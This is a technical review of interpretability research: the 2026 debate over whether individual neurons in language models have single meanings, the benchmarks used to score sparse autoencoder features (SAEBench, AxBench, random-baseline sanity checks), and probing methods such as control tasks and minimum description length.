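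Another approach is to describe the neuron's output directly. A neuron in a feed-forward block always adds the same vector to the running total, multiplied by its activation, and researchers can work out which words that vector makes more likely. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the word "John" both when the prompt concerns a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to two unrelated subjects, and an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases.

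### The dispute over readable neurons

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had started OpenAI's 2023 project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that challenged the field's move away from neurons. He argues that most neurons have one main job and that earlier researchers, himself included, misread them. His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. The neuron responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and it became a standard illustration of polysemanticity. Cammarata now says that it detects a V shape. According to the Hindustan Times, it also fires for foxes and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

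A 30 October revision of the essay makes the claim more modest. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the essay now says that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share.

Three figures dominated the discussion, and they count different things.

| Share | Model | Unit | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | All neurons | Interpretable by the most generous measure of OpenAI's automated project |
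| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning, as judged by Cammarata with modern AI tools |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles, in a preliminary audit | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

The 1.7% is easy to confuse with the 1,700 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so 1.7% is about 5,200 of them and must come from a lower cut-off or a different version of the score. The percentage also reflects how well a 2023 language model could describe and simulate neurons, so a neuron with one clear meaning would fail if GPT-4 described it badly.

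The 70% figure is the closest comparison because it concerns the same network. Its sampling error is small, about four percentage points either way for 500 neurons. But both the tools and the criterion changed. Cammarata was judging whether a neuron's firings belong together, rather than whether a written description predicts them to a set accuracy. To tell how much of the rise from 1.7% to 70% comes from better tools and how much from the new criterion, researchers would have to apply one criterion to both sets of descriptions.

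The 90% figure also comes from a different network and counts poles instead of neurons. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has two. If 90% of all poles have one job, then between 80% and 90% of neurons have one job per pole. Even in those neurons, the two jobs may be unrelated. Cammarata attributes two related jobs to about 7% of all poles and describes another 2 to 4% as not yet understood. The newsletter thezvi praised the work but warned that the rise from 1.7% to 90% was not a like-for-like improvement.

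Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He also objected, the Hindustan Times reports, that explaining part of a neuron's behavior is not the same as explaining all of it. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something dangerous when it fires with another neuron that looks equally harmless.

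The essay partly supports the complaint about definitions. Cammarata writes that the share of neurons with one job depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". He also describes a neuron that began training as a detector for "iy", grew to detect "diy" and then came to respond to "do it yourself". If these count as one job because each meaning grew out of the last, the share of neurons with one job measures whether neurons combine meanings for a reason. That matters for Cammarata's argument that networks don't combine concepts arbitrarily, but someone who wants to predict when the neuron fires still needs to know all three meanings.

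NeuronEval suggests a way to test looser descriptions. "V shape" is broader than "cats and cars", so it should have higher recall, and the pool tables and foxes are evidence that it does. It also predicts activation on many more inputs, so it has more chances to be wrong. If the neuron did not fire on most V-shaped objects, precision would fall, but an evaluator who looked only at the strongest activations would not notice. Another of Cammarata's examples, quoted by thezvi, passed a check of this kind. A neuron that responded mostly to "pr" also fired on strings of encoded characters and on some Bengali text. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the strings and found words beginning with "pr".

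In Goodfire's companion paper of 10 November, which partly answers the question of definitions, Tigges and colleagues agree that a neuron's number of meanings depends on what counts as a single concept. They group a neuron's activations by the components that drive it and the components that use its output, and call each group a mode. Most neurons have either one mode or one whose causal effect far outweighs the rest. They also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They studied a different Qwen model from the one used for the 90% estimate, so their results support the general argument but don't confirm that number.

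Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reach a similar conclusion by studying what neurons output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the model's running total at once. A neuron could still fire on unrelated inputs at different times, as the "John" neuron does, so this result does not show that 99% of neurons have one meaning.

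Other critics doubted that understanding individual neurons would help much in understanding a whole network. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (Newsroom America, 2026) includes comments from two of them. Christopher Potts of Stanford, a co-author of the GPT-2 XL audit, said the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' internals. Hilton's number and Cammarata's can both be right, because knowing what individual neurons respond to explains little about how millions of them work together.

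Two studies give some evidence of how many neurons a nearly complete account would have to include. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in each layer for each token, counting only neurons in the parts of the model that the model had selected for that token. This raised its prediction loss by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous author inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss and measured the share of neurons required in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed for each token grew about twentyfold. Neurons in larger models may be easier to read one at a time, but explaining a single prediction then means reading many more of them.

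An explanation of a neuron can be useful even if it is incomplete. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons partly from their written descriptions and used those neurons to detect harmful text without further training. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

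## Scoring learned features

Researchers can describe and score a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) just as they would a neuron. But an SAE is a separate network trained on the original network's activations, so its features may not match anything in the original. A test of learned features therefore has to check both what they respond to and whether such a match exists.

### Training and reconstruction

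An SAE encodes an activation vector $x$ as a longer vector $z$ of feature activations, then decodes $z$ into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

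The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, and it pushes most activations to zero. Newer designs enforce sparsity differently. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each token, BatchTopK keeps $k$ per token on average, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka SAEs learn nested dictionaries of several sizes to keep general features as well as specific ones.

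Many of the tests below use Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model whose activation vectors have 2,304 numbers. SAEs for it often have 16,000 or 65,000 features, of which 20 to 200 are active on a typical token. Researchers call the number of active features L0.

The SAE training objective doesn't refer to the network's own features, and its sparsity term can favour the wrong ones. Suppose the network has a direction for "mammal" and a perpendicular one for "pig", both of length 1, and represents a pig as their sum. An SAE with these two directions reconstructs a pig perfectly using two activations of 1, for a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. Now replace the "pig" direction with the unit-length direction halfway between the two. Reconstruction is still perfect, but a pig needs only one activation of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The loss is therefore lower when the "mammal" feature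 doesn't fire on pigs.

This fault is called feature absorption. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme case, in which an infinitely large SAE would reconstruct every activation with a single active feature, making it a lookup table that explains nothing.

Researchers usually also check how reconstruction affects the network's predictions. They replace the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and compute

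$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's normal next-token prediction loss, $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ is the loss with the activations set to zero. If $H_{\text{orig}} = 2$, $H^* = 2.5$ and $H_0 = 12$, the score is 0.95, even though the reconstruction raises the loss by a quarter. Setting a whole layer to zero raises the loss so much that even a mediocre reconstruction scores well.

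The formula also averages over all text, so an SAE can omit a rare concept with almost no effect on its score. The formula doesn't measure sparsity either. Principal component analysis, which rotates the activations onto their main directions of variation, reconstructs them perfectly if it keeps every component, but almost all the components are then active on every token.

### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures.

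| Measure | Procedure | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace activations with their reconstruction | The network still predicts text well |
| Automated interpretability | One language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it | The description predicts firing |
| Sparse probing | Train a probe on the few features that best separate texts with and without a concept | A few features capture the concept |
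| Feature absorption (reversed) | Find words where the main "starts with S" feature is weak and other features make up for it | The main feature has few gaps |
| RAVEL | Copy feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" | The model moves Paris to Japan but still has its people speak French |
| Unlearning | Set features for dangerous biology to negative values when they fire | Accuracy falls on biology questions and holds elsewhere |
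| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Delete gender features from a biased classifier of professions | The classifier goes by profession instead |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Delete one class's features and rerun the probes for every class | Only that class's probe gets worse |

For SCR, the classifier's training data might contain only male professors and female nurses, so it can succeed by detecting either gender or profession. The researchers delete the features that matter most to a separate gender probe, then test the classifier on data with every combination. The score is

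$$\frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy before deletion, $A_{\text{abl}}$ the accuracy after it, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. A rise from 60% to 74%, when the directly trained classifier gets 95%, scores 0.4. TPP is the average accuracy drop for the targeted class's probe minus the average drop for the other probes.

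Some of these scores have a high baseline. The automated interpretability test uses 14 texts per feature, four that activate the feature and ten chosen at random. A judge that always answered "doesn't fire" would be right about 71% of the time, so the 0.84 scored by one widely used Gemma SAE is less impressive than it looks. For sparse probing, Karvonen and colleagues use the best single coordinate of Gemma-2-2B's activations as a baseline. It reaches an accuracy of 0.65, and all their SAEs did significantly better.

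Most earlier work compared SAEs by reconstruction quality at a given L0. Karvonen and colleagues found that reconstruction quality doesn't reliably predict the other scores. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but at L0 values between 40 and 200 they did best on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Going from 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction and description scores, but made absorption and SCR worse for most designs. Matryoshka's SCR advantage disappeared on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model.

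These results show that the measures disagree, but they are weaker evidence of practical value, because most of the other measures are proxies too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* recommends dropping two of them, SCR and TPP. When the researchers deleted 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made the SAEs worse. On synthetic data with 10 deletions, TPP's correlation with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones was −0.03. SCR's was 0.65 with 10 deletions but −0.64 with 500. Even with 10, an SAE built from the true features ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

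Sparse probing did better, with a correlation of 0.70 when the probe for a single true feature used one SAE feature. The most reliable version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of the original five. It was still poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. The audit compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, each trained from three random starting points, and on several measures a different variant scored best each time.

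Random variation in the scoring also limits comparisons. The audit scored one SAE five times with different random seeds and estimated the smallest difference between two single scores that would be unlikely to arise by chance. That difference was 0.004 for sae-probes with one feature, 0.035 for the original sparse probing with one feature, and 0.083 for TPP with 50 deletions, where the average score was only 0.094.

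### AxBench: detecting and steering

SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with each other, while *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them with other methods of doing the same job. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, from the published labels of SAE features. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that contained it, and the Gemma model being tested supplied ordinary responses as negative examples. The detection test added harder negatives that used a related word in a different sense.

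In the detection test, each method scores how strongly a text contains the concept. The result is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a random text with the concept scores above a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. In the steering test, each method tries to make the model work the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. A judge model gives each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

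The simplest method based on activations is the difference of means:

$$w = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{concept present}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{concept absent})$$

Researchers detect the concept by taking the dot product of an activation $h$ with $w$, and steer by adding a multiple of $w$ to the activations while the model generates text. For steering with an SAE feature, they add the feature's direction instead. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

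| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, three versions | | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | |

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction for both jobs. It was the only activation-based method to come near fine-tuning on steering.

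The SAE's poor detection score comes mostly from its labels. Choosing a feature with the same labelled examples the other methods used raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about nine tenths of the gap to the difference of means. The dictionary usually contained a useful feature, but the published labels pointed to a worse one. However, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so this test can't show that the better feature captures anything beyond vocabulary.

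Choosing a better detector didn't improve steering, though. The linear probe was nearly the best detector but steered worse than the SAE. A direction that reveals a concept in the activations isn't necessarily the one that makes the model express it. A mismatch between models probably wasn't the main reason the SAEs steered poorly. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B were trained on the base model, while the test used the version trained to follow instructions, but SAE steering scores were about as low on Gemma-2-9B, which had no such mismatch.

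### Ordinary probes, random networks and raw neurons

If SAE features isolate a network's concepts, a probe trained on a few of them should need fewer examples than one trained on raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, probes on SAE features did worse than plain logistic regression when data were scarce, labels were noisy, or the test data differed from the training data. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result on a safety-related task.

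This is strong evidence against using an SAE to detect a concept that already has labels. It is weaker evidence that the features are false, because an ordinary probe can use every direction in the activations, including information the SAE's reconstruction loses.

Untrained networks test more directly whether high scores reflect anything the network learned. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy of it with random weights. The description scores were only slightly higher for the trained network. Sparse probing and SCR clearly separated the two networks. TPP scores were higher for the random one, though the researchers warn against comparing TPP across networks. The random network's features can get good description scores because its activations carry information about the input. An ordinary probe on those activations was 84% accurate, compared with 94% for the trained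 network.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained network and randomises parts of the SAE instead. One version fixes the feature directions at random values, and another lets them move only slightly from their random starting points. A third fixes the encoder weights, which largely determine when each feature fires. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160. The causal editing scores are RAVEL scores.

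| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper's main claim, that the random baselines match trained SAEs, is too strong. It relies on choosing the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on all of them. Across models, layers and designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

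Training can also change the "near random" directions considerably. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which leaves up to 36% of its squared length for training to determine. Under a stricter limit of 0.95, which leaves about 10%, the causal editing score fell only to 0.68 and the one-feature probing score to 0.64. Much of a typical benchmark score therefore doesn't depend on learning the right directions, although training does improve it.

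SAEs with nearly random directions had a description score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A description predicts when a feature fires, which those SAEs could still learn. When the researchers froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5.

SAEs do better against raw neurons. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how well a unit's activations separate $k$ concepts. Let $f_i$ be the distribution of its activations on inputs with concept $i$, $\bar{f}$ the average of these distributions, and $H$ the entropy. Then

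$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(\bar{f}) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

$D$ is 0 if the unit behaves identically for every concept and 1 if the distributions never overlap. On a dataset with 14 topics, the average $D$ was 0.41 for Gemma-2-2B's neurons, 0.62 for an SAE with 16,000 features and 0.68 for one with 65,000. SAEs also scored higher than neurons on the other four datasets.

Part of this advantage may come from sparsity alone. Fereidouni and colleagues set $D$ to 1 whenever all of a unit's activations belong to one concept, so a feature that fires on a single text gets a perfect score. Testing an SAE with random features and the same L0 would show how much this matters. In the 2025 version of their paper, they found that more sparsity doesn't always help. Separability on a set of film reviews fell by 18% when L0 dropped from 116 to 55.

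The neurons in this comparison are coordinates of the running total passed between layers, but the 2026 dispute over readable neurons was about neurons inside the feed-forward blocks. Karvonen and colleagues included feed-forward neurons in a comparison of description scores, and SAE features scored significantly better there too.

Fereidouni and colleagues also tried removing concepts. They scored each removal by subtracting the average drop in accuracy on the other concepts from the drop on the target concept, and did the same for the model's confidence. Weakening activations in proportion to how typical they were of the target worked better on SAE features than on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. Switching the units off entirely worked better on SAE features in only 19 of 40, so the advantage of SAE features depends on the intervention.

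### What defenders say

Defenders of SAEs argue that researchers have often picked the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov made this point in the title of a 2025 paper, "SAEs are good for steering if you select the right features". Wu and colleagues partly agree. They say automated labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts, which partly explains the SAEs' results on AxBench. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a direct reply to AxBench, claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. It uses AxBench's ratings on Gemma-2-9B, with concepts from Stack Exchange forums.

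In AxBench, choosing the feature that best detected a concept didn't help steering, which suggests that researchers would need to choose features by their effect on the output. That requires extra labelled data or experiments, and a fair comparison would allow difference of means and prompting the same extra data or experiments.

The other defence is that SAEs can find concepts nobody thought to label. A probe or a difference of means requires examples of a known concept, so neither can suggest a new one. AxBench itself depends on SAEs for this, because its 500 concepts per layer came from SAE labels. But once an SAE has suggested a concept, supervised methods can often replace it. Generating 144 training examples costs less than a cent by Wu and colleagues' figures, and the difference of means then detects and steers better than the SAE. This makes an SAE most useful for generating hypotheses.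 Detection and steering scores for known concepts don't measure that use, so a benchmark for it would count how many of the SAE's suggestions hold up in later tests.

### Checking a new dictionary

The checks below start with reconstruction because a dictionary that fails this check isn't worth testing further. They end with the dictionary's intended use because that takes the most work to test.

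1. **Reconstruction.** Train the SAE at several sparsity levels, with L0 between about 20 and 200, and compare it with an established design at the same levels. Report the raw rise in the network's loss as well as the loss recovered.
2. **Known features.** Train the same design on synthetic data and count how many common and rare features it recovers. When *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* made some features much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% of them and three other designs 7 to 9%, nearly all of them the most common. Passing is only a minimum, because TopK recovered almost everything in an easier version of the data, yet its frozen variants still came close to the trained one on Gemma-2-2B.
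3. **Random controls.** Train a version with a different random seed, one with frozen directions and one on an untrained copy of the network. Paulo and Belrose, whom *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* cites, found that only about 30% of features recur when the seed changes. A feature that doesn't recur may still be useful, but it is poor evidence that the network has a matching unit.
4. **Individual features.** Test descriptions on inputs that nearly fit them, and look for unexplained gaps of the kind absorption produces.
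5. **Labelled concepts.** Run sparse probing on many datasets alongside an ordinary probe and a word-count classifier. Repeat the scoring with several seeds and ignore differences smaller than the variation between them.
6. **The intended use.** For steering, compare the chosen features with prompting and the difference of means, using held-out instructions. For discovery, collect new examples of each concept that the dictionary suggests, then test by intervention whether the network uses it.

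## Running a probing test

In a probing test, the researcher first chooses a property, then labels examples of it and measures how accurately a probe can predict the labels from a network's activations. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, produces features that nobody has labelled in advance.

### From labels to a score for each layer

Take the tense of a sentence's main verb. The researcher labels a set of sentences "past" or "present" and divides them into training, validation and test sets. They run every sentence through the network, whose weights stay frozen, and save the activations at each layer. They then train a separate probe for each layer, choose its settings on the validation set, and report its accuracy on the test set. The most common probe is linear:

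$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(W h_\ell + b)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$, and softmax turns the result into a probability for each label. Only $W$ and $b$ change during training.

Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the trend across layers as well as the best score, and repeating the test with different random seeds and data splits. Small differences between layers can easily reverse when the seed changes. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) probed ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, for parts of speech. Layer 1 scored higher than layer 2 with one seed (97.48% to 97.31%) and lower with another (97.38% to 97.48%).

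The meaning of a high score depends on the negative examples. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of probing for "is a politician". If the data contain only the names of politicians and of other people, the probe may respond to anything political, including party names. If the negatives are random words, it may respond to any person's name. The researcher needs negatives that share as many properties as possible with the positives, except the one being tested.

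A property of a whole sentence also raises the question of which token's activations to use. The researcher can take the last token or average over all of them, but averaging dilutes a signal that only one token carries. Attention-based probes learn a weight for each token instead. In a simple version, the probe has an extra trained vector $q$ and computes

$$s = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q^\top h_t}}{\sum_u e^{q^\top h_u}}$$

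then classifies $s$. If one token in ten carries the signal, averaging shrinks it to a tenth of its size, while learned weights can preserve nearly all of it. The weights also indicate which tokens the probe relied on, though the network itself may rely on others. The disadvantage is that the probe can learn to search for a giveaway word.

Voita and Titov used a probe of this kind to label phrases by grammatical type. It scored 86.4% on ELMo's first layer and 77.6% on a version of ELMo with random weights above the word embeddings. These embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each word, gave 75.9% on their own. Most of the first-layer score therefore came from information available without ELMo's trained layers, which is why a probing test needs an untrained network as a baseline.

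### How powerful the probe should be

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of activations. A probe with a hidden layer, called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), can also detect nonlinear combinations of them. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) made the training sets in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* large enough for MLP probes, in case a network encodes some properties nonlinearly.

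The probe might compute the property itself. Network A from earlier never computes the exclusive-or of its two bits, and a linear probe can't read it from the hidden layer, but a probe with its own hidden layer can get all four inputs right. More generally, Hewitt and Liang (2019) note in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

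In their tests on ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and an MLP scored 97.3%, so the extra power improved accuracy very little. But for finding each word's grammatical parent in the sentence, a bilinear probe, the equivalent of a linear one for pairs of words, scored 89.0% and an MLP scored 92.3%. Some information about sentence structure may therefore be present in a form that the simpler probe can't read.

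The two part-of-speech probes also made different mistakes. The MLP often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although it is part of a singular name. The linear probe made this mistake less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP had combined separate cues for "proper noun" and "plural". If so, the error came from the probe rather than from ELMo.

Barez and colleagues advise using the simplest probe that works and being cautious about a result if only a nonlinear probe succeeds. They also warn that low accuracy does not prove the information is absent, since a different probe might find it.

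### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They gave each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag, drawn in proportion to the real frequencies of the 45 tags. If "walk" draws "preposition", it counts as a preposition in every sentence. These control tags have no connection with grammar, so the probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. The table gives the selectivity of three probes, which is their accuracy on the real tags minus their accuracy on the control tags.

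| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

High accuracy on the control task's random tags suggests that a probe could have memorised its answers. Cutting the MLP to 10 hidden units lowered accuracy on random tags by 12 points and on real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training and was then the most popular way to limit a probe, didn't help. At a dropout rate of 0.4, the larger MLP's accuracy on random tags rose slightly, to 93.4%.

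Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo's layers with an untrained recurrent network that received the same word embeddings. The control accuracies below are calculated from their other two figures.

| Activations, with a linear probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

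By accuracy alone, ELMo's layer 2 is barely better than an untrained network, which has learned nothing about context. But layer 2 has higher selectivity, which suggests that the untrained network does well because it makes each word easy to identify, and a word's identity is a good clue to its part of speech. The probe on layer 2 has less access to that clue but is about as accurate, so it must depend more on something ELMo learned.

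Control accuracy is meant to measure the probe's capacity to memorise, but in the same table it varies by more than 10 points depending on the activations, even though the type of probe is the same. It therefore also measures how easily the probe can identify words from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a method that gives the model the probing question as a prompt. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity, it would have ranked last in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Reporting both accuracies, not just their difference, makes such cases easier to spot.

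Researchers still use control tasks, and Barez and colleagues list them first among current standards for probing. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows the original method for part-of-speech tags. But assigning labels word by word tests for only one shortcut, and other properties allow different shortcuts.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a probe that predicts whether patching in a given hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so the probe could do well just by detecting position. Suppose half the states come from an early position, where patching succeeds 80% of the time, and half from a late one, where it succeeds 20% of the time. A probe that detects only position would have an AUROC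 of 0.80.

One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, so a probe that detects only position would still get 0.80 on the shuffled labels, and its selectivity would be zero. The actual probes beat this control in all 50 cases reported for the main layers, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. These probes therefore detect something besides position, but the control doesn't show what it is.

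### Description length

Accuracy also doesn't measure how hard it was for the probe to learn the property. A probe might need 100 examples to learn a property from one layer and 100,000 from another, yet reach the same accuracy on both. Voita and Titov therefore measure minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations.

In the version they call the online code, a sender has both activations and labels, and a receiver has only the activations. The sender transmits the first few labels without a probe, which costs $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are $K$ possible labels. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. They retrain after every block, so the total for $S$ blocks is

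$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on them.

Suppose there are 16 labels, each "past" or "present", and two layers to compare. The table gives the probability that each layer's probe assigns to the correct label. We assume this probability is constant within a block.

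| Labels sent | Labels already known | Layer A: probability | Layer A: bits | Layer B: probability | Layer B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 3–4 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 5–8 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 9–16 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 2.6 |
| Total | | | 3.8 | | 9.5 |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 16 bits. Probes on both layers reduce that number, but the probe on layer A starts saving bits much earlier. The two probes might still be equally accurate after training on all 16 labels. Confident mistakes add many bits. If the probe gave the correct label a probability of 0.05, sending that label takes 4.3 bits.

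Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tags, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 is the word embeddings.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random tags than for the real ones. Code length gives the correct order, with longer codes for the random tags, because the probe needs many more examples to memorise them. Across 10 probe designs, the order by accuracy was wrong in eight, while the order by code length was always correct. Code length also ranked layers 1 and 2 consistently across random seeds, although their order by accuracy changed with the seed.

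The other version, the variational code, charges for the probe as well as for its errors:

$$L = \text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The sender and receiver agree in advance on a distribution $\alpha$ over the probe's weights, and training produces a new distribution $\beta$. The KL divergence measures how far training moved the weights from $\alpha$, so a simple probe takes few bits to send. Training also removes units that save fewer bits than they take to send. On layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for random ones.

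The two codes gave similar results on ELMo, though *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which the variational code was often much looser. The online code is also easier to use, because it only requires training an ordinary probe several times. Barez and colleagues suggest considering MDL when accuracy and simplicity conflict, but don't include it in the standards they ask every study to meet.

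A short code can still reflect a shortcut. If every past-tense sentence in the data contained "yesterday", the probe would quickly learn to detect that word, and the code would be very short. MDL measures how easy a pattern is to learn, but whether the pattern is the intended one depends on the data.

### Suites of probing tasks

Conneau and colleagues built one of the early standard suites in 2018. Its 10 tasks each have 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences from a collection of books. Two tasks concern surface facts, such as the number of words in a sentence. Three concern syntax, including one where the probe must detect whether two neighbouring words have swapped places. The other five include identifying the tense, whether the subject and object are singular or plural, and whether someone has replaced a word with an implausible one. The researchers used the suite to compare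 three designs of sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into one vector, under eight kinds of training.

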